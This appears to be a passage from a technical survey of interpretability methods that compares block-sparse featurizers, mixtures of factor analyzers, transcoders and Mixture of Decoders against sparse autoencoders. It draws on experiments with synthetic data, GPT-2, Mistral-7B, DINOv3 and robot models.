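$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_g \lVert D_g E_g\rVert_*$$

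The matrix D_gE_g maps an activation to the block's contribution. Each of its singular values measures how strongly the block passes on one direction, and its nuclear norm is the sum of these values. Penalizing this norm works like an L1 penalty on dimensions.

If the activations that reach a block have variance s along one direction, and the block multiplies that direction by w, the direction adds s(1 − w)² + λw to the loss. This is lowest at w = 1 − λ/(2s), or at w = 0 if s is less than λ/2. The penalty therefore removes weak directions but also shrinks strong ones. With λ = 0.5, for example, the block drops a direction with variance 0.2 and multiplies a direction with variance 1 by 0.75.

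Dalili and Mahdavi tested this on synthetic activations that each combined eight of 128 concepts. Each concept had between one and eight dimensions. SASA had 128 blocks of size 10 and kept eight active. They counted the singular values of D_gE_g needed to reach 90% of the sum of their squares. The penalty reduced this count from 7.1 to 4.2 for blocks matched to one-dimensional concepts, but only from 8.1 to 7.9 for eight-dimensional concepts. It also reduced explained variance from 98.3% to 97.2%.

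The penalty clearly distinguishes small concepts from large ones, but a block that needs one dimension still uses about four. The extra dimensions may carry parts of other concepts, in which case the penalty would do little to remove them.

### What SASA's recovery theorem proves

Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, in a simplified setting, minimising SASA's expected loss keeps a concept in one block. The activations contain a single concept, spread evenly over a sphere of radius t in a subspace of D ≥ 2 dimensions. Each block has at least D coordinates, only one block is active at a time, and λ lies between 0 and t²/D. Under these conditions, every global minimum of the expected loss sends almost every activation to the same block, and that block's map spans exactly the concept's subspace.

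A circle with t² = 2 and λ = 0.5 shows why. If a single block covers the plane, the variance is 1 along both axes, and the block multiplies each by 0.75, for a loss of 0.875. If two blocks instead split the activations by which axis is closer, horizontal or vertical, each does best by reconstructing only its own axis, and the total loss is 1.21. Splitting gives a higher loss because each of the two blocks incurs the penalty for what it passes on.

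This result requires the penalty. With λ = 0, a single block reconstructs the circle perfectly, but so do two blocks that each span the plane and cover half the circle. Selecting by norm removes the L1 incentive to split the circle, but doesn't by itself favour one block over two.

The theorem describes the best possible solution and does not show that gradient descent finds it. It also leaves out activations that contain several concepts, which is the case that matters in practice. For that case, Dalili and Mahdavi cite a condition from signal processing. If the correct blocks are already known and have perpendicular unit vectors, then block orthogonal matching pursuit, which picks blocks one at a time, identifies all s active blocks in a noiseless activation whenever

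$$s < \tfrac12\left(1+\tfrac1\mu\right)$$

Here μ is the largest cosine similarity between any direction in one block and any direction in another. With μ = 0.1, the guarantee covers up to five active blocks.

SASA has to learn its blocks and choose them in one pass, so the condition does not apply to it directly. Real blocks may also overlap too much to meet the condition. With ten active blocks, every overlap would have to be below 0.053, but in a SASA with ten active blocks trained on GPT-2, the median overlap between pairs of frequently active blocks was 0.131. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so selection may still work, but the theory doesn't explain why it would.

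Dalili and Mahdavi also argue that blocks could need less training data, because an SAE that splits a concept over N latents must see at least one example for each. This argument holds in the idealised case without noise, where three random points on the sphere determine the subspace exactly. Covering the sphere to within 0.1t, by contrast, takes at least 200 latents, and seeing examples for all of them with 95% probability takes at least 1,640 activations. The published bounds don't show this advantage until the concept has many more dimensions, because the guarantee for estimating the subspace requires about 1.2 million activations (with d = 768), which is far too pessimistic. Neither bound covers how much data SASA needs when concepts are mixed together.

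### Tests on mixtures of known shapes

Since nobody knows the true concepts in a trained network, the clearest tests use synthetic activations. Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA on synthetic mixtures of four concepts. A TopK autoencoder trained on the same mixtures had spread a 16-dimensional concept over hundreds of decoder vectors. SASA also had 4,096 decoder vectors, but they were grouped into blocks of 16 or 8, and four blocks were active at a time. Dalili and Mahdavi switched off the nuclear-norm penalty to isolate the effect of the blocks.

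The table gives the percentage of variance explained within the subspace of concepts of different dimensions.

| Active coordinates | Design | 1 dimension | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | TopK latents | 99.5 | 98.1 | 96.6 | 94.6 | 92.6 |
| 64 | Blocks of 16 | 97.8 | 98.9 | 98.4 | 97.8 | 95.6 |
| 32 | TopK latents | 99.6 | 98.5 | 96.7 | 94.3 | 47.1 |
| 32 | Blocks of 8 | 91.6 | 96.0 | 97.6 | 84.1 | 83.0 |

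Blocks of 16 did better on every group except the one-dimensional concepts. Blocks of 8 avoided the collapse at 16 dimensions but were worse on concepts with 1, 4 or 12 dimensions. A 12-dimensional concept needs two blocks of 8, and only four blocks are active for four concepts, so there are often too few. The TopK SAE could divide its 32 coordinates more flexibly.

On average, one block of 16 or two blocks of 8 were enough to span a 16-dimensional concept, close to the minimum possible. This is weaker evidence against splitting than it appears, because the SASA and TopK counts measure different things. Dalili and Mahdavi counted the TopK latents that contributed to the concept on actual inputs, but for SASA they counted the blocks needed for the decoder vectors to span the concept. The SASA count would not rise if a second block sometimes represented the same concept instead.

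Fel and colleagues measured recovery more directly. They placed 128 concepts in a 128-dimensional space. Half were line segments, and the rest were circles, disks, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls and helices, all scaled to the same average size. Each activation was the sum of points from four randomly chosen concepts, without noise. They trained every model on 300,000 activations and tested it on another 100,000.

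For each concept, they found the block whose firing best predicted the concept's presence, then used R² to measure how well that block alone reconstructed the concept's contribution, with 1 being perfect. The three block-sparse featurizers scored between 0.93 and 0.97. A method that was given the concepts present scored 0.99, and a TopK SAE scored about 0.53.

The comparison made two allowances for the SAE. For a concept spanning three dimensions, the score used the SAE's three best-fitting latents, and those latents could take negative values. The SAE still scored badly because it had spread the curved concepts over more latents than the score counted. An SAE can tile a sphere with 50 latents, reconstruct every point well and still fail this test, so the low score does not mean that the information was missing from the code.

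The test data follow exactly the model that blocks assume, so the test shows only that blocks work when that assumption is right. The test also scores each concept only on activations where that concept is present. Two particular concepts rarely occur in the same activation, so a block of four could hold both a segment and a sphere and still score well on each. A high R² therefore shows that blocks keep concepts whole, but not that each block contains only one concept.

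### Two designs that depart from block sparsity

Fel and colleagues ran the same test on two other designs whose latents have several dimensions. SMixAE, which Francel introduced for language models in 2026, scored 0.71. Its encoder applies a LeakyReLU, which scales negative values down instead of setting them to zero, and divides the result among experts. Each expert compresses its share to a few numbers, and a batch-level TopK rule selects experts by the norm of those numbers. The decoder applies a separate matrix for each expert, then a matrix that all the experts share.

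Removing the LeakyReLU and selecting a fixed number of experts for each activation raised the score to 0.85. Fel and colleagues attribute the original weakness to the LeakyReLU and the selection rule, but they report the two changes together, so it is unclear how much each helped.

The second design is the mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), an older statistical model that Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, scaled up for language models. It divides activation space into regions. Each region j has a centre μ_j and a few directions of variation, the columns of a matrix W_j. The model generates an activation by choosing one region, moving from its centre along those directions, and adding noise:

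$$x = \mu_j + W_j z_j + \varepsilon$$

Training maximises the likelihood of the activations instead of minimising reconstruction error. For a new activation, the model calculates the probability r_j(x) that it came from each region and reconstructs it as a weighted average:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_j r_j(x)\,\big(\mu_j + W_j\hat{z}_j\big), \qquad \sum_j r_j(x) = 1$$

The largest models that Shafran and colleagues trained had 32,000 regions, each with a centre and ten directions, for a total of 352,000 decoder vectors. As with blocks, the axes within a region are arbitrary. Unlike a block's subspace, a region has its own centre and need not pass through the origin.

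MFA scored only 0.38 on the synthetic test because its weights must add up to one. Suppose one region varies along the horizontal axis, another varies along the vertical axis, and both are centred at zero. Adding a point from each can produce the activation (1, 1). The first region reconstructs (1, 0) and the second (0, 1), so equal weights give (0.5, 0.5), and no weights that add up to one give (1, 1). The weights express uncertainty about which region produced the activation, but the data contain both concepts at once. MFA could represent such sums by giving every combination its own region, but there are about 10.7 million ways to choose four concepts out of 128.

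Fel and colleagues then kept the subspaces that MFA had learned, but selected the k that best fitted each activation and solved for all the coordinates together by least squares. This raised the score to about 0.88, which shows that MFA had found useful subspaces. The modified version no longer follows MFA's probability model, and they present it only as a heuristic.

The low score also doesn't show whether MFA suits real language models, whose activations may not be sums of independent shapes. Shafran and colleagues designed MFA for activations that cluster. They found that it can fragment concepts too, with a broad concept such as emotion typically spanning several neighbouring regions.

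### Blocks can still split concepts

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, examined the Grassmannian design more closely on nearly the same synthetic data. They used 256 blocks of size 3, with four active, and compared them with an SAE with the same number of parameters. They also tried to repair the SAE by grouping its latents after training, with two methods based on how the latents fire. In a second dataset, some concepts tended to occur together.

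| Mean recovery R² | Independent concepts | Correlated concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| SAE latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE latents grouped by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE latents grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |

Grouping latents by partial correlation closed about 70% of the gap when concepts were independent, so much of the SAE's disadvantage came from its latents being ungrouped. It closed only a little over half when concepts were correlated, because latents for different concepts then fire together and are easily mistaken for parts of one concept. This weaker result on correlated concepts is a better argument for blocks than the raw comparison with SAE latents, since Bhalla and colleagues had already shown that grouping after training can recover manifolds in a language model.

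The blocks scored 0.77, well below the 0.93 to 0.97 that Fel and colleagues reported. They searched over settings and reported each design's best result, while Jerpelea and Ananthram used one fixed setting and left out the learned scale. Either difference might explain the gap.

Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten models with different random seeds and counted how many blocks each concept needed to reach an R² of 0.8. In each run, a concept either needed one or two blocks or fell short even with eight. Segments, spheres, helices and tori nearly always needed only one block, while other shapes varied from seed to seed. Every concept needed only one block in at least one run, so none was impossible to recover, and the failures must come from training.

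Splitting occurred with 128, 256 and 512 blocks, even though 128 is one per concept. Allowing more active blocks made splitting worse, and with eight active for four concepts, no concept had a single good block. Bhalla and colleagues saw the same tendency in ordinary SAEs, where extra active latents diluted manifolds.

When two blocks split a concept, they tend to take nearly perpendicular parts of it. This differs from the tiling in ordinary SAEs, where each latent covers a different stretch of a manifold. For a helix, which spans three dimensions, one block might capture the circular motion and the other the movement along the axis, so the helix appears only in their sum.

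Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. Both blocks began to specialise in the same concept at about the third pass through the data. Their subspaces first became more similar, reaching about twice the overlap of random blocks, and then moved apart. Jerpelea and Ananthram suggest that both blocks first learn the concept's strongest directions, and that each then improves on the activations it wins, which reinforces their differences. But perpendicular parts would reconstruct the concept best if both blocks fired together, and they did so only somewhat more often than chance. The researchers say they don't fully understand the process.

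### Tournament Top-K

Their remedy, Tournament Top-K, prevents two overlapping blocks from being active at the same time. For each activation, it goes through the blocks from the largest norm to the smallest. It skips any block whose overlap with an already accepted block exceeds 0.1 and records a win for the accepted block. It stops after accepting k blocks.

Suppose blocks A, B and C have norms 2.0, 1.8 and 1.2, only A and B overlap, and k = 2. Ordinary selection keeps A and B, while the tournament keeps A, skips B because it overlaps with A, and keeps C. On another activation, B may have the larger norm, and the tournament skips A instead. A and B then each have to reconstruct their shared concept alone, which pushes both to learn all of it and increases their overlap. Once the overlap passes 0.5, the block with more wins permanently represents the concept and is always selected over the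 other when both are candidates.

Two thresholds are needed because an overlap of 0.1 is weak evidence. Early in training, many pairs that overlap this much later come to represent different concepts, so the decision has to be reversible at first. The tournament also starts only after about 16 epochs, so that blocks have time to specialise.

On the correlated dataset, the share of manifolds recovered well rose from 0.77 to 0.90. This is a large improvement, but the concepts in that dataset have randomly oriented subspaces. In a real network, related concepts might share directions and also occur together. A rule that never lets both blocks fire could then suppress a concept that is present. Jerpelea and Ananthram report no test of the rule on a trained network, although they found that ordinary blocks split most concepts in the vision models they studied.

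### Mixing block sizes

Blocks of equal size can also merge concepts. With blocks of three, Jerpelea and Ananthram sometimes found three line segments in one block. They tried to solve this by offering 128 blocks of size 1, 38 of size 2 and 90 of size 3 and letting training match them to concepts, but this failed with every selection rule they tested.

Ordinary selection by norm chose the larger blocks too often. A three-dimensional block that contains a segment's direction captures everything a one-dimensional block would, plus any part of the activation along its other two directions. Most segments ended up in three-dimensional blocks, and the recovery of curved concepts collapsed.

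Dividing each norm by the square root of the block size had the opposite effect. A segment and a sphere that both contribute a vector of length 1 would score 1 and 0.58, so small blocks were selected too often. Subtracting a fixed amount per dimension also failed, even though it resembles the penalty Fel and colleagues derived, which also rises with block size. JumpReLU with a penalty on the number of active coordinates failed too.

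The mixed block sizes would have given a lower loss than equal ones if every concept had ended up in a suitable block. But concepts attach to blocks in the first few epochs, and moving a concept later would raise the loss for a long time before lowering it. SASA avoids this by starting with equal blocks and shrinking them, but in the synthetic test its penalty reduced the blocks for one-dimensional concepts only about halfway.

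## Effects of block size in trained networks

In trained networks, researchers have to judge blocks by indirect measures. Most of these measures favour either blocks or single vectors, regardless of which represents concepts better.

### SASA and single-vector SAEs on GPT-2

Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA and three kinds of SAE (TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) on layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, using 300 million tokens. All four had 24,576 decoder vectors and an L0 of 120, as in the earlier example, with SASA's vectors grouped into blocks of six. The table compares SASA with the best of the three SAEs on each measure. Most results are averages over three seeds.

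| Measure | Better if | Best SAE | SASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy score | Higher | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Full first-letter absorption | Lower | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Mean concept-family absorption | Lower | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Member prediction | Higher | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Automated interpretability | Higher | 88.4% | 83.2% |

SASA was trained with normalised activations and a learning rate that rose gradually at the start, while the SAEs had neither, so some of the differences may come from the training setup rather than the blocks.

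The gap in cross-entropy score looks small only because zeroing the activation raises the loss so much. SASA's reconstructions caused 1.3% of that increase and the SAEs' caused 0.3–0.4%, so SASA's raised the loss three to four times as much. Comparing the two at equal L0 puts SASA at a disadvantage, because it has to select vectors in whole blocks while the SAEs can select them one by one.

Full absorption has the opposite bias. A letter counts as fully absorbed when all its main latents are zero and another latent carries much of the letter's direction. The first-letter test treats each coordinate of a block as a separate latent, but when a block fires, nearly all six coordinates are non-zero. Suppose one coordinate usually signals the letter S, but a second coordinate in the same block signals it on the word "snake". The first coordinate is tiny but not zero, so the test records no full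 absorption. If these were two SAE latents, the first would be zero and the test would record full absorption.

SASA's advantage is less consistent on mean absorption, which does not require the first-letter latents to be inactive. Dalili and Mahdavi repeated the first-letter test at three dictionary widths and three values of L0. SASA had the lowest full absorption in eight of the nine settings but the lowest mean absorption in only four, so the fall from 21.4% to 8.7% is weaker evidence for SASA than it first appears.

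For concept families, they scored whole blocks, so the arbitrary axes inside a block don't affect the scores. SASA had the lowest mean absorption in all nine settings, although its lead in one was only half a point. The test favours blocks because it counts one latent making up for another as absorption, but not one vector making up for another inside the same block.

Member prediction, which tests whether weekday latents also encode which weekday it is, allowed both designs up to six coordinates. But a latent was eligible only if it fired on at least half of the family's examples. A latent for Tuesday fires on roughly a seventh of weekdays, so the rule excluded the latents that identify Tuesday best. In a smaller dictionary with an L0 of 30, every SAE scored the same whether the limit was six or 24 coordinates, which suggests that none had more eligible latents to add. In the main comparison,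 raising the limit to 24 increased SASA's score to 94.8% and the best SAE's to 86.7%, halving the gap. A block evidently keeps the members of a family together in one unit, but the SAEs may hold the same information in latents that the test excluded.

Automated interpretability is biased against blocks, because one description has to cover everything that makes a block fire. For example, one SASA block responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region of the block. The gap of three to five points is larger than the noise Chanin measured between single runs, but it could still reflect broader concepts rather than less coherent ones.

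### Comparing models that reconstruct equally well

Comparing models at equal L0 puts blocks at a disadvantage on reconstruction. The results for 12,288 decoder vectors allow a comparison between models with similar cross-entropy scores instead.

| Model | L0 | Active latents | Cross-entropy score | Family absorption | Member prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 30 | 30 | 98.7% | 46.8% | 51.6% |
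| SASA | 120 | 20 | 98.5% | 25.5% | 78.2% |
| TopK | 60 | 60 | 99.2% | 43.4% | 66.1% |
| SASA | 240 | 40 | 99.3% | 36.6% | 68.0% |

SASA needed about four times as many active coordinates as TopK to do as little damage, but fewer active latents. It kept a large lead on both measures of concept quality in the first pair, but most of that lead disappeared in the second. The remaining difference in family absorption is smaller than the variation between seeds, and the difference in member prediction is two points. How much blocks help therefore depends on how accurate the reconstruction has to be.

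### Smaller and larger blocks

In the main GPT-2 setup, shrinking the blocks from six vectors to two raised mean family absorption from 23.9% to 43.4%, but mean first-letter absorption rose only from 11.3% to 13.9%. Dalili and Mahdavi tested more sizes with 12,288 vectors. The table shows their results at an L0 of 120, with the TopK SAE as the block size of one. Member prediction could use up to 24 coordinates.

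| Block size | Active blocks | Cross-entropy score | Mean first-letter absorption | Family absorption | Member prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 99.5% | 13.8% | 49.7% | 84.4% |
| 2 | 60 | 99.0% | 12.3% | 51.4% | 92.4% |
| 4 | 30 | 98.8% | 14.7% | 36.0% | 95.7% |
| 6 | 20 | 98.5% | 15.1% | 25.5% | 95.7% |
| 8 | 15 | 98.4% | 13.2% | 5.1% | 91.4% |

Reconstruction got worse with each increase in block size. Blocks of two had at least as much family absorption as single latents, but larger blocks had much less. Some of that improvement comes from the scoring, because more of the compensation happens inside a larger block, where the score doesn't count it. First-letter absorption, which the test scores by coordinate, showed no trend with block size.

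With an L0 of 30, only five blocks of six are active per token, compared with 15 blocks of two. At this L0, blocks of two had about half the mean first-letter absorption of blocks of six (7.7% against 14.9%) but more than twice the family absorption (19.3% against 7.9%). With only five active blocks, there may be none left to represent something as minor as a word's first letter. At an L0 of 240, blocks of eight had more family absorption than blocks of six, so no block size is best throughout.

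### Months and weekdays in Mistral-7B

Dalili and Mahdavi also trained SASA on layer 8 of Mistral-7B, with 4,096 blocks of size eight. Eight of the blocks responded selectively to month names, compared with 77 latents in the published SAE. Two of those eight blocks accounted for 67% of the group's combined activity on month names. In the dominant block, the average codes for the twelve months form a ring in calendar order.

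Mean first-letter absorption was 25.9% for SASA and 66.1% for the published SAE. But that SAE used an L1 penalty, had twice as many decoder vectors and an L0 of 285 instead of 80, and was trained on twice as much text. Any of these could have contributed to the difference.

The steering tests are more informative because they include controls. The prompts repeat a sentence and stop before the final day or month, as in "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". The model normally gives weekday names a total probability of 90.0% at that point. Dalili and Mahdavi found the block that best detected weekdays and removed the part of Monday's activation that lay in its eight-dimensional subspace, which lowered the probability to 45.2%. Doing the same for months lowered the total probability of month names from 86.1% to 40.9%. Neither removing a random subspace of the same dimension nor subtracting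 a random vector of the same length as the removed part had any effect.

For the reverse test, they replaced the name with an unrelated noun, such as "lamp", and added the block's average contribution on weekday or month names.

| Names | No steering | Average contribution added | Twice the average added | Highest control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 5.6% | 34.6% | 78.7% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 5.0% | 52.0% | 80.1% | 12.0% |

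The controls were random directions and vectors from other blocks, all scaled to the same length. The effect also appeared in unsuitable sentences. Adding twice the month vector to a prompt about weekdays gave month names a probability of 56.8%.

These blocks clearly and specifically influence the model's predictions. But adding an average vector uses only one direction, which a standard latent could also supply, and the tests included no SAE latents. They also did not include moving a code around the ring inside the block to turn Monday into Tuesday, which would test what a block offers beyond a single vector. The removal results leave nearly half the original probability unexplained. The missing information may be in other blocks, or the model may have copied it to later tokens before layer 8.

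### The best block size for DINOv3

Fel and colleagues chose block sizes for DINOv3 by description length. They used final-layer activations, one for each image patch, and allowed an error equal to 20% of the variance. The Grassmannian design gave its shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four. The best block size fell as the number of blocks grew, perhaps because a wider dictionary can cover one concept with several small blocks.

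The result differed for the vanilla design, which has separate encoder and decoder weights. Its best block sizes were one, two and three. A best size of one means that blocks do not always give shorter descriptions than single vectors, contrary to what Fel and colleagues say. The group lasso design tolerated the largest blocks but left larger errors.

Their explanation is that a free decoder can already spread a concept's structure over several blocks. The baseline may also matter, because at a block size of one the Grassmannian design is an SAE with tied weights, which cannot cancel the overlaps between its vectors. Vectors inside a Grassmannian block are perpendicular, so grouping them removes some of the overlap. Part of the gain from blocks of two to four could therefore come from fixing a weakness that a separate encoder doesn't have. The minima were shallow, and Fel and colleagues trust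 the direction of the effect more than any particular block size.

### How many dimensions a block uses

A block can leave some of its dimensions idle. Fel and colleagues measured this with the stable rank of each block's code. If λ₁ to λ_b are the variances of the code along its principal axes, with λ₁ the largest, then

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}{\lambda_1^2}$$

This measure is 1 if all the variation lies along one axis and b if it is spread evenly. Its average levelled off near three, even when blocks had sixteen dimensions available, so they concluded that DINOv3's concepts are about three-dimensional on average.

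The number of dimensions a block appears to use depends heavily on the measure. Stable rank gives little weight to weaker axes, while effective rank, computed from the entropy of the variances, gives them more. If each of sixteen variances is 18% smaller than the one before, the stable rank is about 3 and the effective rank about 11. In the vanilla and Grassmannian designs, the effective rank of sixteen-dimensional blocks was 60–66% of the maximum, or about ten. The group lasso design, whose penalty shrinks codes, was the only one where effective rank was also near three. So a typical block has a few strong directions and many weaker ones. The weaker ones might belong to the same concept or be pieces of others, and neither measure distinguishes these cases.

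Blocks also detected ImageNet classes better than single latents did, and their activation maps were smoother. With 64 active, blocks of four gave maps about five times as smooth as those of single latents. Both tests are somewhat biased towards blocks. For each class, Fel and colleagues fitted the most useful direction inside the block, whereas a single latent has only one direction. A block's norm can also stay constant while the code moves inside the block, which smooths the map.

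### Curves, lighting and generated images

InceptionV1, an older image classifier, has neurons that detect curves, each within a narrow range of orientations. SAE latents divide up the orientations in the same way, with fewer gaps. Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian model with blocks of sixteen and found one block that responds to curves at every orientation.

They then showed the network synthetic curves rotated through a full circle and split the block's contribution into Fourier modes. The first three modes, which complete one, two and three cycles per rotation, carried 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The second mode is the same for a curve and its 180-degree rotation, which may explain why some curve neurons respond to both.

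Fel and colleagues tested whether the higher modes were an artefact, since enough Fourier modes can fit any closed curve. They gave the block an input that contained only the first mode and a matching amount of noise. The second and third modes then each held 0.04% of the variance, so the larger values come from the network.

Each mode takes up two dimensions, so this concept needs six, even though orientation is a single number. A block of three could hold the basic circle and half of the next mode. A block size that gives the shortest descriptions on average can therefore be too small for some of the most interesting concepts.

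Fel and colleagues searched DINOv3 for blocks that varied with lighting, using images of twelve 3D models under a simulated sun, and found two. One tracked the amount of sunlight on the object and the other tracked the amount of shadow, regardless of the object. They report no similar search among SAE latents. They also steered SDXL, an image generator, by setting a block's contribution to values that it takes on real activations. Pictures of pretzels, hats and coffee changed gradually as the setting moved through the block. These are examples without measurements, but they test movement inside a block, which the Mistral experiments did not.

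Jerpelea and Ananthram had less tidy results with blocks of three on DINOv3 and CLIP, another vision model. Removing or adding blocks changed the expected concepts, but most concepts were split over several blocks, and the researchers had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see the effect.

### Guiding blocks with labelled objects

Labels might help gather a concept into one block when training alone doesn't. In *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, Chang and Krutsylo (2026) used the outlines of 75 kinds of object in COCO, a collection of labelled photographs. For each kind of object, they initialized one block with the strongest directions in DINOv3's activations on that object's patches. After a period of ordinary training, they added two losses. One trains a chosen block to reconstruct the difference between the object and its background, and the other trains a block to fire on the object.

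With 4,096 blocks of twelve, the share of the object–background difference that a single block reconstructed rose from 21.4% to 42.8%, while explained variance fell from 80.4% to 76.9%. The starting vectors alone raised that share only to 23.6%, so most of the gain came from the extra losses, one of which rewards almost exactly the quantity being measured.

Even a block of twelve vectors trained for this purpose reconstructed less than half of the difference. In a separate test with 1,024 blocks, going from eight vectors per block to twelve added only 0.8 percentage points while using 50% more parameters. Limited block size is evidently not the main reason concepts split.

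In a second, less circular test, Chang and Krutsylo trained models with just 75 blocks and used language models to judge pairs of image regions that strongly activated the same block. The language models weren't told which method had produced each pair. The two regions shared a specific meaning in 93.4% of pairs for guided blocks and 59.9% for unguided ones. Guidance also helped somewhat with objects whose labels weren't used in training. One guided block detected 66.1% of the images containing such an object, compared with 57.2% for an unguided block, at a false-positive rate of about 5% for both. These comparisons measure the effect of guidance rather than block size.

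### Blocks in robot models

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) applies the vanilla design to models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The baseline is the same design with a block size of one, trained on the same roughly 52 million activations. In one layer, blocks of sixteen had an average stable rank of about 5.3, higher than in DINOv3.

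In the main steering test, two objects sat at opposite ends of a table and the robot was told to pick up one of them. The researchers searched for the smallest set of latents that redirected the planned movement to the other object, then tried that set on new scenes. Recovery is the size of the effect relative to the effect of swapping in the whole activation from a run aimed at the other object.

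| Activations edited | Blocks of three edited | Recovery | Single latents edited | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object's name in the instruction | 2.2 | 83.8% | 3.5 | 81.9% |
| Image patches | 20.4 | 84.6% | 36.3 | 97.3% |
| Token that produces the action | 1.0 | 99.7% | 1.0 | 98.2% |

Blocks needed fewer edits than the SAE in the first two cases, but each block has three decoder vectors. The blocks used about 6, 61 and 3 vectors in the three cases, while the SAE used about 4, 36 and 1. On image patches, the SAE also transferred clearly better to new scenes.

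The result favoured blocks more when the robot carried out the whole task with a fixed edit to the object's name. It put the redirected object in the basket in 93.3% of trials with blocks and 75.0% with single latents, with 60 trials for each method. Blocks did better for all three pairs of objects. But each method had only six fixed edits, one for each direction of each pair, so a few poor choices of latents could explain much of the gap.

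To select training data, the researchers also used a block that fires when the robot recovers from a missed grasp. They retrained the model so that it did not learn from the 1.4% of tokens the block selected. When the researchers closed the gripper too early, the retrained robot took 12.9 seconds to reopen it instead of 3.1, according to the paper's table, though the text gives 14.3 and 1.9. Normal task performance did not suffer. Other ways of selecting the data had much weaker effects, but none of them used SAE latents. The experiment therefore shows that the block was useful, but not that a single vector would have failed.

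### Whether the vision results carry over to language

Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would suit language or video as poorly as single directions suit curved concepts in images, because structure in those domains may be hierarchical or unfold over time. Images contain many quantities that vary continuously, such as position, orientation and brightness. Text has some too, such as dates and temperatures, but many of its concepts are either present or absent.

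The GPT-2 results fit this distinction fairly well. Blocks helped consistently with families of related values and inconsistently with first letters, which have no obvious continuum. However, the two tests score blocks differently, which may explain part of the contrast. The robot study offers a little evidence from text inside a larger system, where editing the object's name took slightly fewer blocks than latents for about the same recovery.

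Reconstruction appears to improve with block size in DINOv3 and to worsen in GPT-2. Fel and colleagues held the number of blocks fixed in the DINOv3 experiment, whereas Dalili and Mahdavi held the number of decoder vectors fixed in the GPT-2 experiment, so the opposite trends are not evidence of a difference between images and text. Running each experiment on the other network would separate the effect of the data from the effect of which quantity was held fixed.

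For now, the range of two to four is a poor guide to the best block size in language models. It comes from one layer of one vision model and shifts when the encoder is untied. In GPT-2, the best size varied from one to eight depending on the measure and on L0.

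## Latents that carry matrices or combine in the decoder

A block limits each latent to one small, fixed subspace. Several newer designs remove that limit. In some, a latent activates a whole matrix, and the model learns to approximate a layer instead of reconstructing an activation. In others, active latents multiply one another or make further dictionaries available.

### Reconstructing an activation and imitating a layer

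Unlike an SAE, which reconstructs its own input, a transcoder receives the input x of an MLP layer and tries to predict the layer's output y:

$$\hat{y} = W_{out}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{in}\,x + b_{in}) + b_{out}$$

The architecture is the same as a TopK SAE's, with one decoder vector per latent. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, uses transcoders with 163,840 latents to study Qwen3 models one layer at a time. Cross-layer transcoders also predict what a layer contributes to later layers.

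Suppose a layer computes y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), so the input (3, 1) gives 2. An SAE trained on the output can copy the 2 with one latent, but its weights don't show that the 2 came from a subtraction. A transcoder needs the encoder vector (1, −1), which shows the subtraction.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) compared an SAE with a transcoder on a small language model. Each of the model's MLP layers had 8,192 neurons, of which only eight fired per token, so the layer's output was a sum of eight known vectors. They trained both methods on one layer, each with 8,192 latents and eight active. The transcoder's normalised error was 0.01 and the SAE's was 0.038. The mean cosine similarity between a true vector and the closest decoder vector was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. This is surprising because the SAE's input is the same output it has to reconstruct,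 and the correct dictionary was one of its possible solutions.

The test suits transcoders unusually well because the layer itself is a linear map, a TopK rule and another linear map. The transcoder kept its lead with other sparsity rules and with 4 or 16 active latents, but the layer it imitated was still far sparser than an ordinary MLP.

In ordinary language models, transcoders imitate layers less faithfully. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared Jacobians, the matrices that describe how each output number responds to a small change in each input number. On one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was only about 0.3. Nearly all of that similarity came from latents that each closely copied a single MLP neuron. The other latents alone reached about 0.05, and they were less likely to reappear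 when training started from a different seed. A transcoder can therefore predict a layer's output fairly well while computing it differently.

### Mixture of Decoders

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, blame the transcoder's inaccuracy on its decoder, which has to build every output from a few fixed vectors. Their Mixture of Decoders (MxD) also imitates an MLP, but each latent switches on a full linear map, called an expert:

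$$z = \phi(E^\top x), \qquad a = \mathrm{TopK}(G^\top x), \qquad \hat{y} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} a_n\,W_n^\top z$$

Like the original MLP, the encoder E turns the input into H hidden numbers z, which are not sparse. The matrix G computes the N latents a, of which only K are active. Each W_n is an H × O matrix, where O is the length of the output.

Storing N separate matrices takes N·H·O parameters. With N = 10,000 and GPT-2 Small's dimensions, H = 3,072 and O = 768, that is about 23.6 billion, or 190 times as many as GPT-2 Small has in total. MxD therefore builds every matrix from shared parts:

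$$W_n = D\,\mathrm{diag}(c_n)$$

All experts share the H × O matrix D. Expert n has only a vector c_n of O numbers, which rescales the output one position at a time. The cost falls to O·(N + H) = 768 × 13,072, or about 10 million parameters. The model also never has to construct the matrices, because the sum simplifies to

$$\hat{y} = (C^\top a) * (D^\top z)$$

where the rows of C are the vectors c_n and * multiplies two vectors position by position.

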